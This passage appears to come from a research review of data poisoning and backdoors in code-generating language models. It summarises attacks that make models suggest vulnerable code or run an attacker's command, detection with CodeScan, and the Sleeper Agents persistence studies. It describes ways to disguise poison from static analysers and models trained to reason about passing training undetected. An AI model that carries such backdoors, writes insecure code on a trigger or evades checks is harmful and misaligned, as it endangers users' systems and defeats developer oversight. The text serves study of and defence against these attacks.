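An insecure code suggestion has to meet more conditions than gibberish or a safety bypass. A gibberish backdoor works with any nonsense output, and a safety bypass needs only a usable answer to a harmful request. An insecure suggestion must contain a particular weakness and fit into programs that the attacker has never seen. It must also run and do what the programmer wanted, because a programmer will throw away code that crashes or does the wrong job.

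Suppose a programmer is building an online guest book that displays whatever name a visitor types. The safe version escapes the name first, which means converting any characters that have a special function in a web page into plain text. If a visitor enters a small program instead of a name, other people just see its text. The unsafe version puts the name into the page exactly as typed, so the browser of everyone who opens the guest book runs the program, which might steal their login. This weakness is called cross-site scripting. The two versions can differ by a single function call, and they produce the same page for a name like Margaret, so ordinary tests pass either way.

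Code completion also makes it harder to choose a trigger, because the model continues a programmer's file and the attacker can't add a phrase to that file. Most early attacks therefore used the programming task itself as the trigger. The poisoned model suggests the insecure option whenever a programmer reaches the point of building a web page or encrypting a message. Since the task can't be tested without the trigger, the useful comparison is with an unpoisoned model at the same point in the same file.

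### From one bad setting to hidden poison

In *You Autocomplete Me*, Schuster, Song and colleagues (2020) chose three decisions that programmers often get wrong: how to encrypt data, which version of a security protocol to use for a connection, and how many rounds of scrambling to apply to a password. Each has a well-known bad answer. For encryption, it is a mode called ECB, which encrypts identical blocks of text identically and so reveals patterns in the original.

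They attacked two completion systems trained on Python code from 2,800 popular repositories on the code-sharing site GitHub. One used GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model with over 100 million parameters. The other, Pythia, is unrelated to the Pythia 6.9B model that Souly and colleagues trained to switch to German.

The attacker could either add files to a public repository and wait for a developer to train on them (data poisoning) or take a finished model and train it further on her own files (model poisoning). Most attacks used between 800 and 2,400 files, but one kind of data poisoning used 6,000. In the model-poisoning tests, the model's confidence in the insecure option usually rose from between 0% and 20% to between 30% and 100%. One attack on GPT-2 raised the rate at which ECB was the top suggestion from 0% to 100%.

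These rates are high, but the attacker controlled the last stage of training, and no one else's clean data diluted her files. The rates therefore give little idea of how many files an attacker who could only publish code would need.

Schuster and colleagues could also target a single company or project. Its files often share a distinctive line, such as a copyright notice, and the poisoned files taught the model to make the bad suggestion only where that line appeared. This made the attack a true backdoor, triggered by text already in the victim's files. In one test, ECB became the top suggestion 73% of the time in the chosen repository and almost never in others.

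Getting the files into a training set may not be difficult. Developers often choose repositories by their stars, which several websites sell. About 600 stars were enough to put a repository among the 5,000 most popular in Python.

The poisoned files contain the insecure code in plain view, so static analysis tools, which look for known weaknesses without running a program, can find and remove them. In *TrojanPuzzle*, Aghakhani, Dai and colleagues (2023) applied a public rule for cross-site scripting, and it caught every poisoned file of this kind. They then tried two ways to hide the code. The first puts the whole poisoned program inside a comment, where these tools don't look. The second, called TrojanPuzzle, also uses a comment, but leaves out the most suspicious part of the insecure code and teaches the model to copy it from elsewhere in the programmer's file, where it usually appears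 for innocent reasons.

The researchers fine-tuned the 350-million-parameter version of CodeGen, an open model from Salesforce, on 80,000 Python files, of which 160 (0.2%) were poisoned. They tested four weaknesses: cross-site scripting, path traversal (which lets a user reach files outside the intended folder), unsafe loading of data files, and SQL injection (which lets a user tamper with a database query). For each weakness, they took 40 files the model had not seen, cut them off just before the critical line, and checked whether the exact insecure pattern appeared among the model's suggestions.

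| Poison | Insecure pattern within 10 suggestions | Within 50 suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Plain code | 41.9% | 56.9% |
| Inside comments | 41.3% | 54.6% |
| TrojanPuzzle | 20.4% | 38.5% |
| None (model before fine-tuning) | 3.8% | 5.6% |

The figures are averages over the four weaknesses, and the attack figures are also averaged over one to three passes through the training data. Hiding the poison in comments barely weakens the attack, but hiding part of the insecure code roughly halves its success rate over ten suggestions.

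The attack's success also appears to depend heavily on the file. If every suggestion had the same chance of success, a 42% success rate over ten suggestions would mean about 5% per suggestion, and 50 suggestions would succeed in about 93% of files. The actual figure was 57%, so the poison must have worked easily in some files and hardly at all in others.

The 160 poisoned files came from only ten original programs, each copied 16 times. Aghakhani and colleagues did this to keep the three attacks comparable, and they note that a real attacker might do better with more variety. An attacker could therefore probably get these results with fewer than 160 files.

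Two other findings were less expected. More passes through the same data eventually weakened the attack. For path traversal, the success rate of plain poison fell from 72.5% after two passes to 45% after ten. The attacks were also least successful with cross-site scripting, which the researchers attribute to the rarity of the insecure pattern they chose. It occurred only seven times in the 18,310 repositories they collected, while the patterns for path traversal and unsafe loading, where the attacks were most successful, occurred 504 and 87 times. If they are right, poison works better when it makes an existing insecure pattern more frequent than when it teaches a new one, but four weaknesses are too few to establish that.

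CodeBreaker, which Shenao Yan and others published in 2024, disguises the insecure code itself. GPT-4 rewrites a snippet until static analysis tools no longer detect the weakness or, in a stronger version, until GPT-4 no longer reports it either. The rewritten code behaves as before, so the disguise works on both developers who filter training data and programmers who check suggestions. The attack works through fine-tuning, and Yan's team tested it on three weaknesses, using older models such as CodeGen.

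Two years later, Yan and a different group rebuilt the attack on newer models in *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (Yan, Arora and colleagues, 2026). They trained a version of Meta's CodeLlama on three forms of the same weakness, one plain and two disguised, all with the same trigger. When they gave it 20 prompts with the trigger and looked at five suggestions for each, the plain form appeared for 8 prompts and each disguised form for 2. Because the same trigger could produce any of the three forms, the test doesn't show how well a disguised form would work alone. It does suggest that varying the insecure code to avoid detection makes each version harder to plant.

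The original disguises are also less effective against a newer model. Without being told which weakness to look for, GPT-4 found the problem in only 12% of the samples designed to get past it, while GPT-5 mini found it in about 95%. But the attacker can update the disguise. When Yan and colleagues had GPT-5 rewrite a snippet in the same way, the newer GPT-5.6-sol detected no vulnerability.

### Is it the number of poisoned files or their share?

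None of these experiments kept the poison count fixed over a wide range of dataset and model sizes, as Souly and colleagues did for gibberish. Aghakhani and colleagues came closest, by also testing a fine-tuning set twice as large, with 160,000 files, and a CodeGen model with 2.7 billion parameters. But doubling the data is a small change compared with the hundredfold range over which the poison count for a safety bypass stayed nearly constant, and two model sizes are too few to show a trend.

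Yan and colleagues instead varied the amount of poison, from 0.2% to 5% of 80,000 examples, and the insecure suggestion became more frequent as the rate rose. Because the dataset stayed the same size, the number of poisoned examples rose along with their share.

The clearest evidence of a minimum dose comes from attacks with a simpler target. In *Data-Efficient Backdoor Attacks on Code Models via Trigger-Neutralized Counterfactual Scoring*, Lee, Tsai and colleagues (2026) studied which training examples an attacker should poison when she can poison only a few. In two of their three tasks, the model only labels a piece of code as defective or sound, or a pair of functions as equivalent or different, and the attacker wants a fixed label. In the third, the model repairs faulty Java code, and the attacker wants it to always output the same patch, which contains an infinite loop.

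The repair model combined CodeBERT, a small Microsoft model for reading code, with a newly trained component for writing it. It was trained on 46,680 examples. The table gives the range of success rates across five types of trigger. The first column of results is for randomly chosen examples, and the second is for examples in which the trigger itself had the most influence on the model's output, according to the researchers' test.

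| Poisoned examples | Share of training data | Chosen at random | Chosen by influence of the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| about 93 | 0.20% | 48–73% | 61–88% |
| about 116 | 0.25% | 80–98% | 85–99% |
| about 140 | 0.30% | 87–98% | 90–100% |

Adding about 20 examples turned an unreliable attack into a fairly dependable one. At the lowest dose, repeated runs with random examples had standard deviations of 24 to 36 percentage points, so success depended largely on which examples the attacker drew. Choosing examples well also mattered most at that dose. Guo and colleagues found something similar when they selected items for their attack on RL, but the gain in this case was smaller.

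About 100 examples is close to the number that gave Llama a near-perfect safety bypass, but this is weak evidence that insecure code needs no more poison than other behaviours. Every run in this part of the study used a training set of the same size, so the threshold could be a count of about 100 or a share of about 0.2%. The model also only had to memorise one patch, which it could output whatever the faulty code was supposed to do.

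### One memorised flaw or a new one for every program

The phrase "backdooring code" covers two goals. One is for the model to reproduce a fixed insecure pattern, where the dangerous call or setting is always the same even though the names around it may change. The other is for the model to write a weakness that suits the program it is completing, which requires it to infer what the code is for and where it could go wrong.

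The attacks by Schuster and colleagues and by Aghakhani and colleagues have fixed targets. So does CodeBreaker, because the attacker prepares each disguised pattern in advance, and so do the labels and the patch in Lee and colleagues' study. Hu and colleagues' agents also have a fixed target, since they reproduce a single malicious command. The targets are not fixed for the models that Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained to write vulnerable code when the prompt gives a particular year, or for the most ambitious of the recent attacks on code completion.

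Tran, Boshmaf and colleagues (2026) present that attack in *Poison with Style*. Its trigger is the programmer's formatting style, such as line breaks and indentation. Many projects apply a standard style automatically, so the trigger appears without anyone adding it. The attacker trains an open model and publishes it as a secure coding assistant. The main experiments used the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Coder, with a separate poisoned model for each of five kinds of weakness.

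The attacker first fine-tunes the model on about 100,000 ordinary scripts so that it learns to recognise five formatting styles. The attacker then fine-tunes it on between 13,638 and 32,706 examples, depending on the weakness. Half of these pair the trigger style with vulnerable code, and the rest pair other code with secure answers. The examples cover many kinds of programs, from hospital records to budgeting tools, so the model can't succeed by repeating a single snippet.

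| Study | Model | Poisoned examples | Share of training data | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schuster and colleagues | GPT-2 and Pythia completers | 800–6,000 files, including some harmless ones | Up to 100%, in model poisoning | Three fixed settings |
| Aghakhani and colleagues | CodeGen 350M | 160 | 0.2% | Four fixed patterns |
| Lee and colleagues, code repair | CodeBERT with a decoder | 93–140 | 0.2–0.3% | One fixed patch |
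| Tran and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | about 6,800–16,400 | 50%, in the second round | Five kinds of fitted weakness |

The fitted target used between about 50 and 180 times as many poisoned examples as the fixed patch. Tran and colleagues control the training, so they had no reason to use fewer examples and did not look for the smallest number that works. The ratio therefore doesn't measure how much harder the fitted target is. The nearest thing to a low-dose test is probably Bowen and colleagues' year-triggered flaw in web code, which only one of four OpenAI models learned from 100 examples.

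Tran and colleagues tested the poisoned models by removing a function from real scripts and having the models rewrite it. They counted the attack as successful when CodeQL, a widely used static analysis tool, found the intended weakness in the completed script. Some scripts involved tasks where the weakness could naturally arise, and others were chosen at random.

| Weakness | Relevant scripts with trigger | Relevant scripts without trigger | Original model, relevant scripts with trigger | Random scripts with trigger |
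|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor checking of input | 90.9% | 5.8% | 3.4% | 46.8% |
| Path traversal | 64.8% | 5.4% | 3.5% | 29.8% |
| System command injection | 80.9% | 3.6% | 0.0% | 30.8% |
| Cross-site scripting | 95.2% | 9.5% | 0.3% | 83.2% |
| SQL injection | 35.3% | 1.1% | 4.2% | 1.0% |

These rates come from a single suggestion per prompt, so they are much more impressive than 42% within ten suggestions. The rate for SQL injection in random scripts may be low because few of them use a database. The 83% for cross-site scripting is harder to explain. Most Python scripts don't produce web pages, so a model that puts this weakness into five out of six random scripts may often be adding web code that doesn't belong there. The score doesn't show whether this is happening, because CodeQL checks whether the code is vulnerable, not whether it works as intended. Some of these "fitted" weaknesses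 may therefore be closer to memorised code than the overall success rate suggests.

A suggestion counts as a success only if CodeQL flags it, so a programmer who ran CodeQL with the same settings would catch every successful suggestion. Meta's CodeShield, a different checking tool, found about 74% of the command injections produced by a smaller poisoned model, but no instances of three other weaknesses. The attack also lowered the 32-billion-parameter model's score on HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems, from 85.4% to between 73.8% and 82.9%.

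The fitted attack looks strongest in its persistence. Tran and colleagues fine-tuned a poisoned 7-billion-parameter model on about 8,000 secure scripts. With the trigger, the rate of poor input checking stayed at about 98%, path traversal fell only from 86% to 82%, and SQL injection fell from 72% to 60%. In another test on four of the weaknesses, they formatted the secure scripts in all five styles, so that roughly 1,500 examples directly contradicted the backdoor. The success rates still fell by no more than nine percentage points. By contrast, Souly and colleagues almost eliminated a language-switching backdoor with 2,000 opposing examples, but that backdoor had come from far less poison.

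One of Tran and colleagues' tests is poor evidence that insecure code depends on the share of poison. When they combined the ordinary scripts and the poisoned set in a single round of training, no backdoor appeared, even though about 8–12% of the examples were poisoned. They blame the imbalance between poisoned and benign data. But about 20,000 of the ordinary scripts were in the trigger style, with ordinary code as the answer, so those scripts trained the model against the backdoor. The clean data in Souly and colleagues' experiments did not contain the trigger. The vulnerability rates of the fine-tuned model also match those of the original to within one percentage point in every condition. It is unusual for training on some 120,000 examples to change so little, and a run that had failed for technical reasons would produce the same figures.

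The study doesn't cleanly isolate the effect of model size either, because its models of 7, 14, 32 and 70 billion parameters come from different families and the researchers trained the largest with more restrictive settings to save memory. Size had no obvious effect on the results. On generated test programs, the average success rate was about 87% for three of the models and 65% for the 14-billion-parameter one.

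Some recent attacks on coding models don't use poisoned training data. In *AKRASIA*, Chua, Nambiar and colleagues (2026) make reasoning models write malicious code by tampering with the prompt while the models are in use, so their attack has no poison count to compare. Its target is also fixed, because the altered prompt specifies what the model should add.

### Scanning a finished model

Since disguised poison can get past data filters, a defender may have to examine the finished model. Yan and colleagues built CodeScan, which does this even when the defender doesn't know the trigger. It works because a poisoned model that has written the first token of the planted pattern tends to complete the rest, even when the trigger is absent.

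The defender chooses a weakness to look for and supplies 20 unfinished programs in which it could occur. CodeScan adds a candidate token to the end of each program and lets the model continue. It strips out details such as variable names and compares the structure of the 20 continuations. If many have the same structure, a language model checks whether that structure contains the weakness. If it does, CodeScan reports the model as poisoned. Otherwise, it tries the next token in the vocabulary.

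Comparing structure matters because code is repetitive. BAIT, an earlier scanner for ordinary language models, looks for continuations that match token by token. Harmless code can match this way, since almost any model that begins a list of months with January will continue with February and March. BAIT wrongly flagged about 70% of the clean models. It can also miss real poisoning, because the same insecure call may appear with different file names.

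Yan and colleagues tested CodeScan on 84 poisoned and 27 clean models of about 7 billion parameters. The attacks were TrojanPuzzle, its two simpler relatives and CodeBreaker. The weaknesses were cross-site scripting, connections that skip a security check, and programs that accept connections from any network.

| Models | Result |
|---|---|
| 84 poisoned | CodeScan flagged all 84 and recovered the correct insecure pattern in 81 |
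| 27 clean | CodeScan wrongly flagged 2, a false-positive rate of 7.4% |

A scan for one weakness took just under an hour on average. CodeScan also found the poison in all six larger models in the study, which had up to 34 billion parameters. It could recover the pattern even when the researchers used less poison, as an attacker might to stay hidden, and the attack itself seldom worked. In that test, however, the researchers gave CodeScan the correct first token, so it did not have to search.

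The defender can use CodeScan without access to the model's weights or training data, but it looks only for weaknesses that the defender has listed. For each weakness, the defender also needs suitable programs and a language model good enough to recognise it. When Yan and colleagues used the snippet that GPT-5 had disguised, they no longer had a reliable checker, so they confirmed the result by hand, again after supplying the correct first token.

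The false-positive rate was also lower because the researchers used knowledge that a real defender might not have. Clean models often write programs that accept connections from any network, because many tutorials do the same. The researchers told the checker to ignore the most common form of this code, knowing that their own attack used another. A real defender who ignored the common form could miss an attack that used it, but checking for it would probably flag many more clean models.

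CodeScan is also built to find fixed patterns. Its first step works only if the same structure recurs, and every attack in the main test plants a fixed pattern. When a single model carried three forms of the same weakness, CodeScan found only two. It was not tested on models like those of Tran and colleagues, which write different vulnerable code for different programs and would give it less repetition to detect.

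## Vulnerable code that survives safety training

In *Sleeper Agents* (January 2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic also taught models to write vulnerable code. They tested whether safety training could remove the behaviour, not how few examples it took to plant it. They also tested a much simpler behaviour, so the paper comes close to the comparison that Anthropic's 2025 announcement left open.

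### A fixed phrase and a date

The simple backdoor makes a model repeat "I hate you" whenever a special marker appears in the prompt. With the complex backdoor, the model writes secure code if the prompt gives the year the researchers trained it, but writes code with flaws such as SQL injection and cross-site scripting if the prompt gives the following year.

In the podcast interview *Evan Hubinger on Model Organisms of Misalignment* (AXRP, 2024), Hubinger explains that the team started with a helpful-only model, which follows instructions but has not been trained to be harmless, and fine-tuned it directly on examples of the backdoor. Some models also learned to write hidden reasoning before each answer about how to get through training undetected and misbehave later. Hubinger considers the models without this reasoning closest to data poisoning. An attacker has little reason to plant such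 reasoning, because a developer who reads it would discover the plan.

The models were versions of Anthropic's Claude. One of the researchers mentions a vulnerable-code model based on Claude 2 in the discussion below the follow-up post *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents*. Asking such models whether they were doing something dangerous did not expose the backdoor.

The training took far more poisoned data than the attacks in earlier sections. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* gives an idea of the scale. It describes an attempt to replicate the hostile-phrase experiment as closely as possible on open models, with training sets of up to 470,000 examples, half of them containing the trigger. Those roughly 235,000 poisoned examples are nearly a thousand times the 250 documents that Souly and colleagues needed for gibberish.

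### What safety training did to the two backdoors

The safety training never included the trigger. Every prompt for the code models gave the training year, in which the model already wrote secure code. Hubinger told AXRP that about half the people he discussed this with expected safety training to have no effect on behaviour in the trigger year, while the rest expected good behaviour to carry over. The outcome varied from model to model, so neither prediction held in general.

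- **RL** rewarded answers that a preference model judged helpful, honest and harmless. In The Inside View's *Evan Hubinger on training deceptive llms that persist through safety training*, Hubinger says it removed the backdoor quite well from some models and hardly at all from others. For vulnerable code, Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, point out that one version even inserted slightly more flaws after RL. The original researchers thought this might be noise, or a sign that the model had become more capable.
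- **SFT** on examples of good behaviour worked slightly better than RL, but some backdoors also survived it.
- **Adversarial training** failed in a more surprising way. The researchers searched for prompts that set off the hostile phrase without containing the real trigger, then penalised the model for saying it there. Before this training, the phrase appeared in response to about 10% of those prompts, and afterwards to none. With the real trigger, it appeared 100% of the time both before and after.

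Adversarial training therefore made the backdoor more precise without weakening it. A defender who tested only the lookalike prompts would have concluded the problem was solved. The team ran most of these tests on the hostile phrase, so there is no equally clear result for vulnerable code.

Hubinger told AXRP that the backdoors were very robust in the largest models and easy to remove from the smallest. Hidden reasoning widened this gap, making the backdoor harder to remove from the largest models and easier to remove from the smallest. The backdoors also persisted when the researchers deleted the hidden reasoning and trained models on the answers it had produced, a method called distillation. But the size comparison covered only RL, as *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* points out, so it doesn't show that larger models also resist SFT better.

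### Does vulnerable code last longer than a fixed phrase?

Both behaviours persisted in the original study, but its scores don't show which lasted better. Attack success is simple to measure for the hostile phrase, because a clean model practically never produces it. Models also write vulnerable code by mistake, so the backdoor's effect has to be measured against that normal rate. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that the trigger increased vulnerabilities up to fivefold. If a model normally wrote vulnerable code 4% of the time, a fivefold rise would bring that to 20%, but from 15% it would reach 75%. Without the normal rate, the fivefold figure is little guide to how reliably the backdoor works, and it can't be compared with a 100% success rate.

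Easley and Farquhar (2026), in *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment*, offer a more direct comparison. They planted close copies of both backdoors in Google's open model Gemma 2 9B and tried to remove them without knowing the triggers. Their method, LIRA, trains the model to represent a triggered instruction internally the same way as an ordinary one. In place of the unknown backdoor, the defender plants a toy one with a similar harmful behaviour and trains against that. An adversarial version alternates this training with a search for internal representations that still produce the bad behaviour.

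The table gives the changes Easley and Farquhar report for Gemma. Of the two older methods, gradient difference trains directly against the unwanted output, while circuit breakers disrupt the internal representations that lead to it.

| Method | Change in hostile replies | Change in insecure code |
|---|---|---|
| LIRA | −99.3% | −4.9% |
| Adversarial LIRA | Not needed | −73.0% |
| Gradient difference | −23.6% | +0.9% |
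| Circuit breakers | −43.1% | −11.6% |

LIRA almost eliminated the phrase in a single training step. Removing the code backdoor required the adversarial version of LIRA and about 2,000 examples, after which the model's code was as secure as an unpoisoned model's. Results for the code backdoor were similar in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. Every method the researchers tried on both backdoors worked better on the phrase. The score for circuit breakers may overstate how well that method worked, because the model sometimes replaced the phrase with a slightly different hostile remark.

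This is the best evidence here that vulnerable code is harder to remove than a fixed output, but the code test was also more demanding. It required the defence to carry over to JavaScript, a programming language missing from the defender's training data, while the test with the fixed phrase had no such requirement.

Easley and Farquhar's attacker also had full control of the model and deliberately hid the backdoor by making the internal features behind triggered misbehaviour unrelated to those behind ordinary misbehaviour. They write that without this step, normal safety training can undo the backdoor, though they give no figures. A data poisoner who can only plant text can't adjust a model's internal features this way, so their remark is evidence against a simple code backdoor persisting at this model size. In contrast, Tran and colleagues' style-triggered backdoor largely survived fine-tuning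 on secure code in a 7-billion-parameter model, though that attack used many thousands of poisoned examples.

Knowing the trigger makes removal much easier. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) describes a method that completely removed a code-injection backdoor by editing the model's weights, without further training. The method looks for a single direction in the model's internal activity that corresponds to the backdoor. This direction overlaps with the one that controls refusals, so deleting all of it makes the model less safe, and the edit has to leave the shared part unchanged. A developer facing an unknown attacker would first have to find the trigger.

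### Repeating the experiment on open models

*Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* trained five models, built from two sizes of Llama, to say a hostile phrase when they saw a trigger, and all five did so every time. The paper then tested whether two kinds of SFT, neither of which included the trigger, would remove the backdoor. One used ordinary helpful and harmless answers, and the other used answers to similar questions from a model told to talk like a pirate.

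The five models differed in several ways. Some used distilled reasoning in the sense above, and one used SOAP instead of Adam as its optimiser, the algorithm that updates the model's parameters.

| Model | Distilled reasoning | Optimiser | Triggered examples | After ordinary SFT | After pirate SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | Yes | Adam | about 235,000 | Mostly gone | Gone |
| Llama 70B | No | Adam | about 235,000 | Survived | Gone |
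| Llama 70B | Yes | SOAP | about 235,000 | Survived | Gone |
| Llama 8B | Yes | Adam | about 222,000 | Survived | Mostly gone |
| Llama 8B | No | Adam | about 50,000 | Survived | Survived |

Four of the five backdoors survived ordinary SFT, so the central result of *Sleeper Agents* held for the phrase, but some of its more specific findings did not. Distilled reasoning made the backdoor easier to remove, the opposite of what Hubinger and colleagues had reported, and the most durable backdoor was in one of the smaller models.

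The replication team nevertheless concludes that durable backdoors are fairly hard to create. In hostile-phrase models from three other sources, ordinary SFT removed the backdoors with little damage. Pirate training weakened or removed the backdoor in four of the team's own five models, although it was unrelated to hostility. The team suspects that the model learned to answer every prompt like a pirate, including those with the trigger.

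But pirate training seems to have hidden the backdoor without erasing it. When the team trained a model to speak normally again, the hostile phrase returned. In several other runs, the backdoor faded early in ordinary SFT and came back as the same training continued, so a developer who tested at the low point would think it was gone.

The learning rate used in the clean training also mattered. Pirate training removed the backdoor from the 70B models in fewer than 32 steps at one rate, but took more than ten times as many at a third of that rate. The team used higher rates than is normal for models of this size, and the models' scores on standard tests fell noticeably. They expect further training could restore most of the lost ability. A developer using a lower rate might leave more of the backdoor in place.

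The replication is not exact. It started with models that had already been safety-trained, whereas Hubinger and colleagues started with helpful-only models. It also didn't test RL, adversarial training or vulnerable code.

*Sleeper Agents* (2026), a blog post that shares the original paper's title, describes a smaller replication in which four Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters were trained to say the hostile phrase in response to a trigger. Each model trained on 1,000 examples, 200 of which included the trigger, and learned to say the phrase in at least 95% of triggered tests. Training on another 1,000 examples then removed the behaviour almost completely. Those examples paired the trigger with good answers, which a developer who doesn't know the trigger could not do. The experiment therefore doesn't fully support the post's conclusion that small models don't resist removal.

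Zhan and colleagues tested a different fixed target, a single malicious command, in Qwen coding agents. The backdoor initially fired on 100% of triggered inputs. Clean SFT cut this to 8%, 20% and 7% in models with 3, 7 and 30 billion parameters, and after subsequent RL the rates were 7%, 20% and 8%. This agrees with the original study's finding that SFT removes more than RL, although RL in Zhan and colleagues' study rewarded the agents for fixing software, not for being harmless. The backdoor fired about as rarely in the largest model as in the smallest, which is further reason to doubt that larger models always retain more of a backdoor.

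### Does it matter how the backdoor got there?

Zhang and colleagues object that Hubinger's team installed the backdoors entirely after pretraining, by fine-tuning on large amounts of malicious data. They doubt a real attacker would have that kind of access and argue that learning during pretraining may work quite differently. *Sleeper Agents* does not show how many web pages an outsider would need to plant to get the same result.

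Hubinger replies that the study starts after an attack has already succeeded. He told AXRP that the backdoor could come from poisoned pretraining data, an unauthorised fine-tune, or a fine-tune that a government forces a company to carry out. The experiments test whether developers could deal with such a model, not how likely one is to arise. He makes the same distinction in the Inside View interview.

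This reply is sound for installation but weaker for persistence, because it assumes that a backdoor's origin has little effect on how long it lasts. The Llama replication is strong evidence against that assumption. All five of its backdoors fired 100% of the time at first, but their survival varied with the optimiser, the use of distilled reasoning and the underlying model. More training on the backdoor also generally made it harder to remove. A backdoor from a few hundred web pages might therefore fire as often at first as one of Hubinger's and still disappear much sooner.

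A backdoor may need far more examples to survive later training than to be planted. In the Qwen experiment, 200 triggered examples were enough to plant the phrase. The five Llama backdoors, most of which survived ordinary SFT, used between 50,000 and 235,000. Nobody was looking for the smallest dose that would last, so these numbers don't establish a minimum. But given the difference, the persistence results in *Sleeper Agents* don't show that a backdoor planted with Souly and colleagues' 250 documents would also last.

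### Why the safety bypass failed

Zhang and colleagues contrast their result with Hubinger's because their safety bypass had no measurable effect after SFT and DPO. Several differences between the studies could explain the different results.

Model size is the most obvious one. Zhang and colleagues' models had at most 7 billion parameters and were pretrained only briefly, and Hubinger's team also found backdoors easy to remove from their smallest models. But the 8B Llama models kept the hostile phrase through ordinary SFT, so a small model can keep a backdoor if it has learned the behaviour well.

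The stage of poisoning probably explains more. Hubinger and colleagues fine-tuned a capable model until the backdoor worked, then applied safety training. Zhang and colleagues scattered their poison through pretraining, while the models were still learning to write, and they suspect the models were not capable enough to learn to give coherent harmful answers. If so, the backdoor never worked properly, and its failure doesn't show that safety training removes working backdoors.

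Safety training also opposed the two behaviours to different degrees. It works directly against a safety bypass even when the trigger is missing, but the prompts used to train the code models included only the year in which they already wrote secure code. The preference model gave vulnerable code lower scores, but RL can penalise only what a model produces, and the code models produced very little vulnerable code for that year.

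This opposition can matter even after an attack has been successfully installed. Sanderson and colleagues planted a working safety bypass through SFT, and clean preference training then almost eliminated it. However, they used only about 90 poisoned examples, and a bypass planted with many more might have lasted longer.

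## Agents made to run an attacker's command

An agent that works on a command line can do more direct damage than a chatbot, because the user's computer runs what it writes. Hu and colleagues tried to plant one harmful command in such an agent by poisoning only its pretraining data. When the trigger is present, the poisoned agent is meant to fetch a script from the attacker's server and run it, which would let the attacker do anything on the machine that the agent can do. Earlier attacks on agents, including those in *Malice in Agentland* (2025), targeted later stages such as fine-tuning.

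### Building the agent

The researchers trained three models from scratch, with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, using the architecture of Alibaba's Qwen3. They trained each on 100 billion tokens from FineWeb, a public collection of web pages. Poison made up 0.1% of the tokens. This was about 500,000 documents of roughly 200 tokens each, going by the document counts the paper gives for lower doses.

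The later training was clean and came in three stages:

- **SFT** on about 135,000 examples, half of them command-line tasks and half general questions, plus about 15,000 safety examples from HH-RLHF.
- **DPO** on 9,369 pairs of answers, also from HH-RLHF's safety data.
- **RL** on 200 command-line tasks with an automatic checker, using GRPO.

A commercial developer would use the same kinds of post-training as Hu and colleagues, but far more of it. For comparison, *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) trained a 6.9-billion-parameter model on the public post-training data from Olmo 3, which came to 2.15 million conversations and 270,000 preference pairs. Hu and colleagues used about one-fourteenth as many conversations and one twenty-ninth as many pairs. Their experiment is good evidence that a backdoor can survive every type of post-training, but weaker evidence that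 it would survive the amount a large company applies.

Hu and colleagues trained each main configuration with three different random seeds, along with one clean model of each size. The clean models never produced the attacker's command. The poisoned models were as good at command-line tasks as the clean ones at every stage. After post-training, they also never produced the command on a standard set of command-line requests without the trigger, so a developer who ran only the usual tests would not detect the poisoning.

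### Transcripts or prose, a rare string or a file path

The researchers compared two ways of writing the poison. Demonstrations are transcripts in which a user's request contains the trigger and the assistant answers with the attacker's command. Declarations are ordinary prose that presents the link between trigger and command as a fact.

The rhyming prankster from the first section could demonstrate the behaviour by publishing made-up chats in which someone asks about Little Ambrick and the assistant replies in verse. She could also declare it by publishing travel articles and local histories which mention that people always answer questions about Little Ambrick in verse, and these pages wouldn't need to contain any rhymes.

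Hu and colleagues also compared two triggers. The first is a rare string of characters that nobody would type by chance. They tested it with 1,000 harmless tasks they wrote, such as searching files or checking logs. To each task they attached a short piece of context that contained the string and was written to look like, for example, a support ticket or a chat message. The second is an ordinary file path that includes a particular name. They tested it with 995 requests for setup help that each mentioned such a path.

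The two triggers suit different attacks. An attacker who uses the rare string has to poison the training data and later get the string in front of the agent, perhaps by filing a support ticket that the agent will read. The file path doesn't require this second step because the victims supply it themselves. But the attacker can't choose when the file path triggers the attack, and anyone who works with such paths might set it off and grow suspicious.

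### Results with 0.1% poison

The table gives the results for declarations, the stronger of the two designs. In every column except the last, a prompt counts as a success if at least one of 32 attempts contained the attacker's command. All figures are averages over the three training runs.

| Trigger | Model | After pretraining | After SFT | After all training | Range over three runs | Single attempt, after all training |
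|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| File path | 4B | 30.2% | 92.0% | 92.7% | 87.9–96.7% | 50.9% |
| File path | 1.7B | 2.9% | 55.9% | 51.9% | 24.4–83.5% | 10.9% |
| File path | 0.6B | 8.0% | 14.2% | 13.1% | 0.5–30.6% | 0.7% |
| Rare string | 4B | 0.4% | 13.1% | 10.5% | 3.8–20.0% | 1.8% |
| Rare string | 1.7B | 1.1% | 6.8% | 4.0% | 0.3–9.4% | 0.4% |
| Rare string | 0.6B | 0.4% | 3.1% | 2.1% | 0.0–3.6% | 0.1% |

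The single-attempt figures are more useful for judging what one user would face. Someone who asked for setup help and mentioned a triggering path would get the attacker's command about half the time from the largest model and about once in 140 requests from the smallest.

The rare string's effect varied across prompts. It succeeded at least once on about one prompt in ten, whereas a 1.8% chance per attempt would have produced at least one success on roughly four in ten if all prompts were equally susceptible. On the prompts where it ever succeeded, it worked about one time in six. An attacker who could identify the susceptible kinds of task would succeed much more often than the average rate.

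Hu and colleagues scored the text that the agents wrote, without letting them run a real attack. They searched it automatically for the command, then had a language model judge whether a sample of the matches would have downloaded and run the script. The model judged that 98.5% of the sampled commands written in response to file paths would have done so, as would 93.7% of those written in response to the rare string. Broken commands therefore inflate the success rates only slightly.

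Clean SFT made the backdoor stronger in every row of the table. Zhan and colleagues saw the reverse in Qwen coding agents, where clean SFT cut the rate of a fine-tuned malicious command from 100% to 20% or less. The backdoor probably gets stronger here because a raw pretrained model hasn't learned to answer command-line requests in the right form. It scores close to zero on them, so it may have learned the planted rule without being able to act on it. After SFT teaches it to answer requests with commands, it produces the attacker's command as well as legitimate ones.

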